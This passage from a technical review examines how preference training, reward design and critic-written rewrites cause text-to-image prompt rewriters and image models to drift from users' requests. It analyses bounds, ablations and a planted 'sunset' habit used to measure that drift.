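The inequality is correct, but it would also hold for plain DPO, for Promptist, or for a rewriter that replaced every prompt with the same phrase, because it contains neither α nor the training loss. The right-hand side takes the prompt drift as given, so the proposition doesn't bound it.

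The constant ε isn't small either. The distance between two vectors of length 1 is √(2 − 2 · cosine similarity), which is 0 for identical vectors, about 1.41 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Even with a text-image similarity of 0.32, which is higher than any average in the Sem-DPO tables, ε would be about 1.17.

Another problem is that the definition of drift uses cosine distance, but the triangle inequality requires ordinary distance. A cosine distance of 0.2 corresponds to an ordinary distance of 0.63. Adding 1.17 gives 1.80, which would allow a CLIP score as low as −0.62. At a cosine distance of 0.35 or more, the bound exceeds 2, so it rules out no CLIP score.

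A real bound on prompt drift does follow from the optimum that includes the penalty −α · d, provided that both labels occur as often as the scorer's preferences imply. At that optimum, reward minus α times drift, minus the KL penalty, is at least as high as it is for the reference model. Rearranging gives

average drift after training ≤ average drift of the reference model + (gain in average reward) / α

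If α = 8 and the average reward rises by 0.8, training adds at most 0.1 to the average drift. A larger α tightens this bound. The bound is guaranteed only if training reaches the optimum, and it doesn't limit the drift already present in the SFT model.

### Comparing the winner with the loser

*When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects one of Sem-DPO's omissions by scoring both members of a preference pair against the prompt. Its method is meant to make video generators obey the laws of physics without departing from their text prompts. An automatic judge chose the more physically plausible of two videos, and a separate model, ViCLIP, scored how well each video matched the text. In one pair, the winner had better motion but showed a whole lemon when the prompt asked for a slice.

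Their method, PSDPO, subtracts the loser's text-match score from the winner's to get ΔS. If ΔS is zero or positive, the pair keeps a weight of 1. Otherwise its weight is exp(ΔS / τ), where τ now controls how quickly the weight falls. At their setting of τ = 0.02, a winner that scores 0.01 lower than the loser gets a weight of 0.61, and one that scores 0.05 lower gets 0.08. A pair keeps its full weight if the winner is the more faithful of two poor videos, whereas Sem-DPO would reduce that weight. The disadvantage is that a winner that matches the text badly can have full influence if the loser is no better.

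The physically preferred video had the lower text score in 51.5% of the 10,000 pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected if physical plausibility and text match were unrelated. Meng and colleagues nonetheless treat this as a systematic conflict.

They compared the stages of training on VBench, a benchmark for generated video. The semantic score was 77.51 after SFT and 77.01 after plain DPO, so preference training slightly lowered measured fidelity here, unlike in the Sem-DPO experiment. Adding the weights raised the score only to 77.08. It rose to 78.25 when they also left the conflicting pairs out of the first 1,000 of 3,000 training steps.

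Looser weights did worse than no weights. The semantic score was 76.22 at τ = 0.05 and 73.61 at τ = 0.10, compared with 77.01 for plain DPO, even though the method becomes plain DPO when τ is very large. On another benchmark, VideoPhy-2, all three weighted versions matched the text slightly better than plain DPO. Because the results are so uneven, the 0.07-point gain on VBench is weak evidence that the weights alone helped.

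Meng and colleagues also prove a bound, which, unlike the Sem-DPO drift bound, depends on the weights. If no pair's gradient is larger than G, conflicting pairs contribute at most G times their average weight to the gradient at each step. Leaving those pairs out for a third of training cuts the bound on their total contribution by a third. This limits one influence on the model's parameters, but the semantic content of the videos could still change for other reasons.

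### Similarity terms inside the loss

Das, Trivedy and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Kernels*, put embeddings into the training objective itself. They add a term that compares how similar the chosen and rejected answers are to the prompt:

κ[ log( π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) ) + γ log( s(x, y_w) / s(x, y_l) ) ]

Here s is embedding similarity, γ sets the strength of the new term, and κ is a kernel function that reshapes the combined value. A separate divergence penalty keeps the model close to the reference model.

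If the encoder is frozen, the similarities of two fixed training texts are constants, and simply adding them to the objective would leave its gradient unchanged. They affect training only because κ is nonlinear, so the constants change how steeply the objective responds to the probabilities. With a squared kernel, for example, the gradient is proportional to the value being squared, so a more faithful winner can get a larger update. The similarity term is then another way of weighting pairs, and it still doesn't measure new text that the model writes.

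Das and colleagues tested the method on 12 text datasets covering factuality, reasoning, safety and similar tasks, and reported better results than DPO. Their most elaborate version, which mixes several kernels, needed three to four times as much computation. None of the tasks involved rewriting image prompts.

Prasad, Borah and colleagues applied the same kind of objective to image generators in *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). They built about 100,000 pairs from about 25,000 prompts in hate-speech datasets. In each pair, the chosen picture was free of visible hatefulness and the rejected one was not. The rejected picture may well follow the prompt more closely, so success on this benchmark is not evidence of fidelity to a request.

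## Large-language-model rewriters rewarded for matching the request

Sem-DPO adjusts preference labels after a scorer has produced them. Several teams have instead changed what the scorer measures, by having a vision-language model compare each picture with the user's request. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) at TikTok and the University of Maryland trained two versions of a rewriter this way. The versions differ only in whether the reward includes beauty, so their results show how rewarding beauty affects fidelity.

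Their rewriter also skips SFT, the stage that caused most of the measured loss in Promptist and the Sem-DPO experiment. It starts as an ordinary instruction-following language model (a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in the main tests) and is trained directly with DPO. In early experiments, SFT had made the model explore less and overfit to its training prompts.

### Votes on pairs of pictures

The training data are about 60,000 prompts without example rewrites. They come from Pick-a-Pic v2, a collection of real users' requests, and T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects, attributes and positions. For each prompt, the rewriter produces five candidates and the image model draws a picture from each. A 72-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, then compares the pictures two at a time on up to four criteria:

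- Quality covers implausible anatomy, geometry, shadows and similar faults.
- General alignment is a question-based check. For "four apples on a table", the judge might ask whether there are four apples, whether there is a table, and whether the apples are on it.
- Physical alignment covers counts, positions, and whether each colour or size belongs to the right object.
- Aesthetics is about whether the picture looks beautiful.

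The "general rewriter" learns from the first three criteria and the "aesthetics rewriter" from all four.

Five pictures make 20 ordered pairs. In each pair, the better picture on each criterion gains a point and the other loses one, while a tie changes nothing. The candidate with the highest total becomes the chosen rewrite, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected rewrite.

These votes record which picture is better but not by how much, so a wrong number of apples counts no more than a slightly wrong shade of red. Suppose one picture has the right number of apples, and another has the wrong number but looks prettier and more plausible. For the aesthetics rewriter, the two alignment criteria favour the first picture and the other two favour the second, so the totals are equal. If the judge overlooks the number on one alignment criterion and calls a tie there, the second picture wins.

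The judge always compares the pictures with the original prompt, but Chen and colleagues instruct it not to count extra content as misalignment "unless the additional stuff overwhelms the main focus". The reward therefore follows the lenient definition of drift, so a rewrite loses votes for contradicting the prompt but not for most unrequested additions.

### Six rounds of DPO

Each round uses 10,000 prompts. The current rewriter generates the candidates, so the pairs reflect its latest behavior, and a copy of it becomes the new reference model. The KL constraint therefore limits how far the rewriter moves in one round, but not how far it moves across all rounds.

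If every round reached the exact optimum for an unchanged reward, each would multiply the starting probabilities by exp(r/β), so six rounds would have the same effect as one round with a β six times smaller. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1, so six rounds correspond to a β of about 0.017. In the two-apple example, 10% of the rewrites have drifted at the start. If the judge prefers the wrong number by 53 to 47, one round would raise the drifted share to 27%, and six would raise it to 99%. If the judge prefers the right number by the same margin, six rounds would cut the share below 0.01%. Real training won't reach these optima, but repeated rounds still make a small bias in the judge matter much more.

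In the experiment, quality, aesthetics and alignment all improved over the first six rounds, which made one full pass through the training data. After that, alignment kept improving while quality and aesthetics declined. The usual worry is the opposite, that pictures will become prettier but less faithful to the request. Chen and colleagues describe this result as a trade-off between the measures and suggest that repeating the data may cause overfitting.

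The rewrites also grew steadily longer. For "an anime girl in a kimono", the general rewriter had added cherry blossoms and a garden by the fourth round and a waterfall by the fifth. The sixth rewrite dropped the waterfall but kept the blossoms and garden. The general rewriter was the version meant to be faithful to the request, but its reward did little to discourage such additions.

### One more reward, for beauty

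In the main test, GPT-4o compared pictures for 500 held-out Pick-a-Pic prompts with pictures from the OpenAI image generator DALL·E 3. Each cell below gives the win rate for alignment, then for aesthetics.

| Image model | Original prompt | General rewriter | Aesthetics rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.419 / 0.314 | 0.561 / 0.476 | 0.424 / 0.818 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.360 / 0.350 | 0.575 / 0.491 | 0.391 / 0.800 |
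| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.425 / 0.230 | 0.542 / 0.456 | 0.401 / 0.799 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.392 / 0.181 | 0.421 / 0.268 | 0.317 / 0.612 |

The general rewriter improved both measures on all four image models. Adding the aesthetics reward removed most of the alignment gain on the two FLUX models and lowered alignment below that of the original prompts on the other two. Both alignment rewards remained, but their share of the votes fell from two thirds to half.

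The published examples include clear contradictions. One user asked for a fat black man in a suit watching iguanas in a petting zoo. The aesthetics rewriter put "a lavishly dressed black man" in a golden chair among fountains and waterfalls, and left out his weight. The general rewriter kept his weight and the suit, but made him African American and had him feed the iguanas. For "a low light photo of a city at night", the aesthetics rewriter kept the phrase "low-light photograph" but moved the scene to dusk and added "a kaleidoscope of twinkling lights". The picture was too bright, and a check for missing words in the rewrite wouldn't have caught this.

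Chen and colleagues also removed rewards from the general rewriter one at a time, using FLUX.1-schnell. The alignment win rate fell from 0.561 to 0.521 without the general alignment reward and to 0.504 without the physical alignment reward. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 0.02, so these drops could be partly noise. The drop of 0.137 from adding the aesthetics reward is much too large to be noise. They didn't remove both alignment rewards at once, so we can't tell from this experiment what the quality and aesthetics rewards would do alone.

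On GenEval, the general rewriter raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.70 to 0.79, mostly by improving object placement. But it lowered Janus-Pro's score from 0.79 to 0.68, and that model's counting accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Chen and colleagues suspect that Janus-Pro had overfitted to GenEval, because the same rewriter improved its results on T2I-CompBench++. If they are right, GenEval's short prompts already suited Janus-Pro, and the rewriter should have left them unchanged.

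### RePrompt and a rewriter that judges itself

*RePrompt* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to reason about a scene's layout before writing the new prompt. SFT was followed by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with a KL coefficient of 0.04. GRPO samples several outputs for a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

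Half of the visual reward comes from ImageReward and half from GPT-4V's assessment of semantic consistency and visual quality. Other terms reward the correct format and a length between 15 and 77 tokens. Wu and colleagues describe the semantic part as alignment "with the input", meaning the original prompt. They don't specify whether ImageReward receives the original or the rewritten prompt, and the formula for the total reward includes both.

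On GenEval, rewriting prompts with the untrained Qwen model lowered FLUX's counting score from 0.75 to 0.63, although the overall score rose from 0.66 to 0.68. Supervised fine-tuning left counting at 0.64. Adding reinforcement learning on the reward raised counting to 0.77, slightly above its score without rewriting, and the overall score to 0.76.

RePrompt also partly tests the effect of training on a preference scorer alone. In runs without SFT, the overall GenEval score was 0.70 with ImageReward alone, 0.69 with GPT-4V alone, and 0.72 with both. The untrained rewriter scored 0.68, so ImageReward didn't reduce overall fidelity, although counting stayed at 0.63. But ImageReward was trained partly on annotators' judgements of alignment, so this doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding beauty. GenEval also tests only objects, numbers, colours and positions, so it can miss unrequested scenery.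 Wu and colleagues found that training on either reward alone was unstable and produced worse samples, and they suggest that a single scorer encourages overfitting to particular patterns.

*Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner ablation. Its 8-billion-parameter vision-language model both writes the prompts and judges the pictures. The model scores each picture from 0 to 5 on aesthetics, likely human preference, and alignment with the original prompt. The candidate prompts with the highest and lowest totals form a DPO pair. As in Promptist's reward, a high aesthetic score can offset poor alignment because the scores are added.

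They tested the rewriter with Stable Diffusion v1.5:

| Prompt given to the image model | CLIP score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.27 | 5.50 |
| Rewrite after SFT | 0.25 | 5.95 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 0.24 | 6.59 |
| After DPO without the alignment points | 0.22 | 6.61 |

In the full system, SFT again caused most of the loss in CLIP score, but here DPO lowered the score by a further 0.01 instead of raising it. Without the alignment points, DPO lowered it by 0.03. This is direct evidence that preference training can itself cause drift and that rewarding alignment reduces it. The alignment points barely lowered the aesthetic score.

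The evidence is weak, though. Yang and colleagues report scores to only two decimal places, without error margins, and don't state whether the CLIP score uses the original prompt or the rewrite. The remaining preference criterion also depends partly on the text, so removing the alignment points didn't remove every incentive to follow the request. Even the full system adds things the user didn't request: for "Astronaut rides horse", its rewrite specified a fantasy portrait with more horses in the background.

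### Scoring against the original prompt or the rewrite

All three teams say they reward a match with the user's request. As the earlier example of two apples and three showed, an output can score perfectly against the rewrite even when it doesn't match the request.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *VisualPrompter* how misleading such a score can be. They calculated the CLIP score between each picture and the rewrite that produced it, and had a vision-language model answer yes-or-no questions about the picture, derived from the original prompt. The table shows averages over four image models on the DSG benchmark of 1,060 prompts, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

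| Prompt given to the image model | CLIP score against that same prompt | "Yes" answers about the original request |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 31.71 | 74.6% |
| NeuroPrompts | 25.41 | 71.1% |
| Promptist | 31.77 | 72.2% |
| BeautifulPrompt | 31.63 | 51.1% |
| VisualPrompter | 32.69 | 78.4% |

Pictures made from BeautifulPrompt's rewrites match those rewrites almost as well as pictures made from the original prompts match the originals, but they contain far less of what users requested. With Janus-Pro, the CLIP score between the pictures and the prompts used to make them was slightly higher for BeautifulPrompt (32.10) than for the original prompts (31.83), while the share of "yes" answers fell from 79.5% to 55.3%. Wu and colleagues report that BeautifulPrompt tends to omit critical information. NeuroPrompts preserved much more of the requests than BeautifulPrompt, but its CLIP score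 against the rewrite was well below BeautifulPrompt's.

Comparing pictures with the rewrite is still useful for testing whether an image model follows long prompts, and it can supply training data. *PromptEnhancer* trains its reward model on pictures paired with rewrites, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores pictures against the user's prompt. That is the right text for detecting drift, although the scores may be less accurate for short prompts than for the long ones used in training.

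*PromptEnhancer* also filters its SFT examples for lost meaning, which Chen and colleagues don't do with their rewrites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded examples with changed meaning, missing information or incoherent language, leaving 611,921 of a million. Annotators then compared pictures generated from the candidate rewrites and kept the rewrites whose pictures best matched the user's intent and looked best, which left 485,119 examples.

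A judge that scores images against the original prompt can't check extra details when the prompt is short. If the prompt asks for two apples on a plate, an image can get full marks with or without a silver knife. Avoiding such additions requires a separate rule or a rewriter that changes less.

### Looking at a picture before rewriting

VisualPrompter takes the second approach and needs no training. It first generates a picture from the original prompt, and a language model splits the prompt into small concepts such as "man", "old" and "unicycle". A vision-language model checks which of these are missing from the picture. The language model then adds detail only to the missing concepts and writes a new prompt. This step leaves the prompt unchanged if no concepts are missing.

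However, a final step adds style words, which can introduce drift. In an example from the conference version, *VisualPrompter* (2026), a request for an old man riding a unicycle becomes a prompt about a man balancing on one "with a single upright wheel, high quality, 4k, outdoors, elegant". The wheel helps describe a unicycle, but the request did not place the man outdoors.

An ablation with Stable Diffusion 2.1 shows how much the picture check contributes. With the original prompts, 72.1% of answers were "yes". When a language model rewrote all the prompts directly, the share fell to 67.8%, apparently because it added irrelevant details. Expanding the concepts without checking a picture gave 71.9%, and the full method gave 77.0%. Keeping the original prompt and drawing another picture whenever the first one failed gave 73.8%, so about a third of the full method's gain could come from a second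 attempt.

VisualPrompter is guided and evaluated with the same kind of question, and models from the Qwen2-VL family answer the questions in both cases. This overlap probably favours the method. When Wu and colleagues replaced the final step with NeuroPrompts, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.81 to 6.24, but semantic consistency declined notably. They concluded that training on the aesthetic score may encourage superficial features at the expense of meaning.

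In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) built FaithRewriter because text-only rewriters "may over-infer missing details". In their example, a rewriter turns "a glass of water turned upside down" into a fluent description of water hanging in mid-air. FaithRewriter checks pictures only while preparing training data, because checking one for every request is slow.

To build a training pair, a language model first writes an ordinary rewrite of the prompt, and an image model generates an image from it. A vision-language model compares the image with the original prompt and discards the example if there is no clear failure. Otherwise, it identifies the words that caused the failure and revises them. Its instructions forbid dropping secondary objects, changing attributes or introducing unrelated details. The image model then generates an image from the revised prompt, and a judge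 checks whether the new image fixes the failure, preserves the original request and avoids new errors. A revision becomes the chosen rewrite only if it passes all three checks, and the first rewrite is then the rejected one.

Both rewrites in a pair are long and detailed, so DPO can't fit the labels just by making the rewriter more verbose. The reference model is also safer than usual, because its SFT examples are rewrites that passed the checks. After training, the rewriter works from text alone.

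Liu and colleagues tested it on a new benchmark with ten questions per prompt. Qwen-Image generated the images, and three vision-language models evaluated them. The two measures below, both from GPT-4o, are accuracy on the questions and a rating of overall alignment. All the rewriters in the table use the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Prompt given to the image model | Question accuracy | Alignment rating |
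|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60.28 | 3.939 |
| Rewriter trained on unchecked rewrites | 69.40 | 3.814 |
| RePrompt, adapted to Qwen3 | 68.91 | 3.857 |
| FaithRewriter | 73.71 | 4.098 |

The rewriter trained on unchecked rewrites and RePrompt both scored higher than the original prompts on question answering but received lower alignment ratings, and the other two evaluators gave the same pattern. Added detail may help an image model draw the requested items while making the whole picture less like the request, but the ratings don't show why alignment fell. FaithRewriter improved both measures. Its training and test prompts come from the same kind of pipeline, which may inflate its results, and on GenEval it raised the score only from 0.87 to 0.89.

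## An image model that learned its critic's unrequested additions

FaithRewriter's training data came from a vision-language model that corrected prompts after an image had failed. Other teams train the image model on such corrections, so that it can draw the right picture from the user's own words without a rewriter. Li and colleagues studied what else an image model learns this way. When the critic that wrote the corrections mentioned sunset light in every rewrite, the trained image model put sunset light in most of its pictures.

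The method is distillation, not preference optimisation. The image model learns to imitate the predictions that a copy of itself makes from the rewrite, without a preference scorer or pairs of chosen and rejected outputs. The results therefore can't show whether DPO causes drift. The method is closer to supervised fine-tuning of a rewriter, which also uses rewrites as targets, and the results show what happens when those rewrites contain things nobody requested.

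### A teacher with a longer prompt

The image models in these experiments start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step the model predicts a velocity, which is the direction in which to change the noisy picture, and the prompt influences that prediction. In distillation, a copy called the teacher receives the rewrite y, while the model in training, the student, receives only the original prompt x. Training minimises the squared difference between their velocities on the same noisy picture:

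‖ v_student(x) − v_teacher(y) ‖²

*PE-OPSD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distilled a prompt rewriter's output into an image model, Z-Image-Turbo, so that users would get the rewriter's benefits without waiting for it to run. The rewriter, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned "five bears and a donut" into a storybook scene with pink icing, mossy stones and a forest. Training raised the image model's GenEval score on the original prompts from 0.737 to 0.863, slightly above the 0.850 that the untrained model reached with the rewriter. The rewriter sometimes altered or omitted a subject or attribute, so Lin and colleagues added a consistency check to exclude contradictions, but they meant the model to learn additions such as the forest.

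Li and colleagues wanted to teach an image model only corrections. In each round, the model draws one picture per prompt and a critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, checks it against the request. If the picture fails, the critic writes an improved prompt for the teacher.

The difficulty is that the original prompt is usually already correct. If a user asks for four brown monkeys and gets three, putting "four" into the prompt changes nothing. This was the case for all 1,341 valid errors that the critic identified in the first round across three image models. To give the teacher any new information, the critic has to elaborate, and it elaborated a lot. The median prompt grew from 10 words to between 22 and 25, depending on the image model, and 59% to 74% of the rewrites added a setting or lighting that the user hadn't mentioned. The mossy log in the earlier monkey example was one such addition. (The critic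 had instructions to mention sunset light there, but nobody told it to add a log.)

### Separating the fix from the scenery

Li and colleagues compared the teacher's velocities under four prompts to find out how much of the training signal was correction. The critic's wording is shortened here.

| Symbol | Whose wording | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| x | User | four brown monkeys |
| x′ | User, with the error | three brown monkeys |
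| y | Critic | four brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset |
| y′ | Critic, with the error | three brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset |

Using the rewrite instead of the original prompt shifts the training target by v(y) − v(x), which splits into three parts:

v(y) − v(x) = [ v(y) − v(y′) ] − [ v(x) − v(x′) ] + [ v(y′) − v(x′) ]

The first bracket is the change from three monkeys to four in the critic's wording, and the second is the same change in the user's wording. They have opposite signs, so they cancel if the model responds to the change the same way in both wordings. The last bracket is the rewrite drift. It compares two descriptions of the same wrong picture, and it contains the log and the sunset but no correction.

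As a toy example, suppose a velocity has just two components, the first pushing towards four monkeys rather than three and the second towards the sunset scene. Let v(x) be (1, 0), v(x′) be (0, 0), v(y) be (1, 5) and v(y′) be (0, 5). The signal, v(y) − v(x), is then (0, 5), which is all scenery. The correction, v(y) − v(y′), is (1, 0), and it is missing from the signal because x and y both ask for four monkeys.

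With real velocities, most of the signal can lie in directions other than the fix. Li and colleagues made the comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using 1,146 failed pictures with noise added back. At high noise, when the model settles the overall layout, only 5.7% of the signal's energy (its squared length) lay along the fix. The share was 3% to 4% on Qwen-Image-2512. On FLUX.2-klein it was about 20% over much of the noise range and fell to 3% only when the picture was almost pure noise.

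The two versions of the fix also cancelled less completely than in the toy example. The median cosine between them at high noise reached about 0.7 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but never exceeded 0.35 on Qwen-Image. So the full signal contains more than scenery, although little of it points towards the correction.

The training results are consistent with this. Li and colleagues measured alignment on GenEval2, where a vision model answers questions about each requirement in the original prompt. The score is 100 times the geometric mean of the vision model's probabilities for the expected answers, so one clear failure lowers it sharply. Training on full rewrites raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score only from 19.6 to 21.4 and lowered FLUX.2-klein's from 23.5 to 20.0. The share of pictures with plain backgrounds fell from 62% to 48% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 51% to 40% on FLUX.2-klein. It rose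 slightly on Qwen-Image, so the critic's ordinary scenery didn't carry over to every model.

### Planting a sunset

A fall in plain backgrounds could have several causes, so Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test by giving the critic a habit they chose. They added one line to its instructions, telling it to always describe the scene as lit by warm, golden sunset light, and then counted sunsets in the trained model's pictures. Separate versions of the critic favoured cold, overcast light or the look of a vintage photograph.

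The added line hardly changed the critic's diagnoses. On the same 800 Qwen-Image pictures, the critics with a lighting habit made the same pass-or-fail decision as the ordinary critic about 99% of the time. But the lighting requested in the added line appeared in all of their rewrites and in none of the ordinary critic's. A second vision-language model, InternVL3.5-38B, did the counting by answering a yes-or-no question about each picture.

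On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a fixed teacher, the share of pictures with sunsets rose from 2.2% to over 80% by the fifth round. Li and colleagues also tested a "cross-author pair", which uses v(y) − v(x′) to push the student away from the observed error. That difference equals the fix plus the rewrite drift, so it still includes the sunset. When they replaced the teacher with the latest student at the start of each round, this method produced sunsets in 98% of pictures within two rounds, because each new teacher had already learned some of the habit. Their own method, Hindsight Twins, stayed below 4%.

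The next table shows Stable Diffusion 3.5's results on test prompts. Each cell gives the alignment score, followed by the share of pictures with the planted habit.

| Planted habit | Before training | Full rewrite | Cross-author pair | Hindsight Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset light | 19.6 / 2.2% | 19.4 / 82.1% | 16.0 / 99.6% | 30.2 / 2.4% |
| Cold light | 19.6 / 7.2% | 20.6 / 52.3% | 24.0 / 57.3% | 22.7 / 7.5% |
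| Vintage film | 19.6 / 2.6% | 22.0 / 84.4% | 11.4 / 99.9% | 31.2 / 2.9% |

A developer who watched only the alignment score could easily miss the unrequested additions, because the score's questions don't cover them. With the cold-light critic, more than half of the cross-author pair's pictures had the planted lighting, yet the pair scored higher than Hindsight Twins. On Qwen-Image, the same method raised the score from 31.8 to 37.6 while putting sunset light in 98.6% of pictures.

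Training also made sunset light more common than the rewrites alone did. When Li and colleagues left Qwen-Image untrained and used the sunset critic's rewrites only to redraw failed pictures, 65% of the final pictures had sunset light. After training on the full rewrites, the figure was 87%, although the model now received only the original prompts. With no rewrite to compare with the request, the drift is visible only in the pictures.

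The same test would work on a prompt rewriter. A developer could choose an addition that is easy to recognise and rare in the rewriter's normal output, such as a sunset, and put it in the example rewrites for SFT. For DPO, the developer could always prefer a candidate that mentions a sunset. Counting sunsets before and after each stage, on prompts that don't ask for them, would show how much of the habit each stage passes on. The count before training matters because some features are already common. Qwen-Image drew cold light in 13% of pictures before training, so a rate of 14% afterwards is no evidence of a new habit.

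### Filling the same blank twice

Hindsight Twins keeps the critic's long description but removes its effect from the training target. For each failed picture, it works as follows:

1. The critic names the error ("three brown monkeys") and the intended fix ("four brown monkeys"), then writes a new prompt with a blank where that phrase belongs.
2. The program fills the blank once with the fix, to make y, and once with the error, to make y′. The two prompts are identical outside the blank.
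3. A text encoder represents each word partly through its neighbours, so changing "four" to "three" slightly alters the representation of "sunset". To prevent this, the program copies the representations of the surrounding words from y to y′.
4. The program adds noise to the failed picture, and the teacher predicts velocities for x, y and y′.
5. The student, which receives only x, learns to match the target below.

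target = v(x) + 2λσ · [ v(y) − v(y′) ]

The noise level σ runs from 0 to 1, so the correction is strongest at high noise, where the two versions of the fix agree best. The constant λ sets the correction's overall strength and is 1, 2 or 4, depending on the image model. In the toy example, the bracket is (1, 0), which strengthens the push towards four monkeys and adds no scenery. If a picture passed the critic's check, the target is just v(x), which discourages changes to what already works.

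With the ordinary critic, the alignment score rose from 33.9 to 45.3 on Qwen-Image and from 19.6 to 30.7 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On FLUX.2-klein, it rose only from 23.5 to 25.4 after six rounds, while the cross-author pair scored 27.3. By the twelfth round, Hindsight Twins led by 31.4 to 29.3.

Without copying the word representations, the sunset critic raised sunsets on FLUX.2-klein only from 2.7% to 4.7%, but plain backgrounds dropped from 51% to 15%. Most of the scenery that leaked through was something other than the planted sunsets, so counting only sunsets would have understated how much the copying mattered.

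### Random mistakes and repeated habits

Critics also make mistakes, so Li and colleagues tested how much damage wrong corrections do. In each round on Stable Diffusion 3.5, they replaced a random share of the valid critiques with critiques of other failed pictures. Replacing a quarter lowered the alignment score of Hindsight Twins from 30.9 to 30.4, and replacing half lowered it to 28.4. Sunsets stayed below 2% throughout.

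They then did the opposite, keeping the critiques correct and adding some of the rewrite drift back into the target. With the sunset critic, a drift term a quarter as strong as the correction was enough to produce sunsets in 95% of pictures. When they increased the drift term until the method matched a version of the cross-author pair, the alignment score fell from 30.2 to 16.0.

The mismatched critiques pull the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out over many prompts, whereas a sunset in every rewrite pulls it the same way each time. But the mismatches were random by design, so the experiment provides little evidence about systematic errors, such as those from a critic that regularly miscounts.

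### Asking the critic for restraint

An obvious remedy is to tell the critic not to add anything. Li and colleagues tried this with instructions adapted from *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method that also trains an image model on a critic's revised prompts. There, critics write notes on a failed picture, and a language model merges the notes into a new prompt and is told to "invent nothing" that they don't contain.

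Restraining the ordinary critic reduced unrequested scenery. The median rewrite on Stable Diffusion 3.5 shrank from 23 words to 15, and after training on these rewrites the model drew plain backgrounds about as often as before training. But restraint also removed most of the small benefit, lowering the alignment score from 21.4 to 20.1. When the critic could add only words of emphasis, such as "exact", the score was 19.5, about the same as with no training. The score for Hindsight Twins also fell as the rewrites got shorter, from 30.9 to 27.2 and then to 24.8.

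Instructing the sunset critic to add nothing didn't block the planted habit. Training on its "restrained" rewrites still put sunset light in 75.5% of pictures, and the cross-author pair reached 99.3%. This was a harsh test, since the critic was also instructed to add a sunset every time. The restrained rewrites were slightly longer than the unrestrained ones, at 33 words versus 31.

An example from UniEvo-VL shows how additions can get past such a rule without any planted habit. The request was "a photo of two sinks", and the first picture showed one. The critic's note corrected the number, but it also specified white basins, silver faucets, pedestal bases and a tiled wall. The merging model put all of these into the new prompt without inventing anything itself. As a second check, Wu and colleagues kept a revised prompt only if its picture satisfied the original request. This check is unlikely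 to catch such additions, because they told the critic to ignore extras that don't change what the user asked for.

### Habits nobody planted

Planting a habit tests whether a training method passes additions on, but it doesn't reveal which habits a critic already has, and those can be hard to predict. In the experiment that added drift back, only 4.5% of the ordinary critic's rewrites mentioned warm light. Yet at full strength, one training run put sunset skies in 26% of its pictures, while another filled its backgrounds with detailed scenery instead.

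Wu and colleagues looked at their model's output and found a habit that nobody had deliberately planted. Some pictures had muted colours and plain, light backgrounds. The critic had been instructed to prefer natural light and moderate contrast, and one of the worked examples for the merging model added a plain background. They consider the pattern consistent with a bias from these instructions, and they warn that small biases could accumulate. They also report that pictures with this look scored higher on their measures of human preference, so the habit would have looked like an improvement to anyone relying on a preference score.

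Hindsight Twins may itself push image models toward plain backgrounds. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the ordinary critic, plain backgrounds rose from 62% of pictures before training to 76% after six rounds and 83% after nine. On Qwen-Image they rose from 21% to 29%. Li and colleagues describe this as preserving clean backgrounds, but it changes what users get without their asking for it. The study doesn't test the cause. Objects may be easier to draw correctly, or easier for the critic to check, when there is nothing behind them.

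## Checking rewrites with an AI judge and with people

Li and colleagues knew to count sunsets because they had deliberately made their rewriter add them. With an ordinary rewriter, nobody knows in advance what to count. Researchers have tried two solutions. One is to have a language model compare each request with its rewrite and mark what changed. The other is to give people a specific picture to reproduce and measure whether a rewriter helps them get closer to it. The two methods treat unrequested additions in opposite ways.

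### An audit of nine rewriting methods

Kim and colleagues used a language model as the judge in the November 2026 version of their paper, mainly to check their own method, RATTPO. RATTPO uses a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rather than training a rewriter. For each request, the model searches for a prompt that does well on whatever scorer the developer supplies. It starts with eight paraphrases of the request. In each of the next 19 rounds, it reads the best and worst prompts so far, writes four guesses about what the scorer rewards, and turns each guess into two new prompts. RATTPO then returns the highest-scoring of the 160 prompts.

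RATTPO requires pictures to be scored against the original prompt, not the rewrite. One of the scorers is DSG, in which a vision model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the picture shows what the original prompt describes.

To check whether the rewrites kept the prompts' meaning, Kim and colleagues gave a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each original prompt and its final rewrite, but not the pictures or the name of the method. The model checked for drift in style, entities (the objects and characters in the scene), attributes, counts and relations, and labeled each "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

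The rules aren't entirely consistent about omissions. Under the definitions, removing an entity, an attribute or a style is drift, but leaving out a number or a relation is acceptable if nothing contradicts it. Under the closing instruction, however, the judge should answer "yes" only for contradictions and incompatible changes, so a missing object could pass too. In one published example, the user wants an oil painting of a raccoon in a top hat, holding a cane and a garbage bag, and Promptist's rewrite leaves out the bag. That is drift under the definitions but might not be under the closing instruction.

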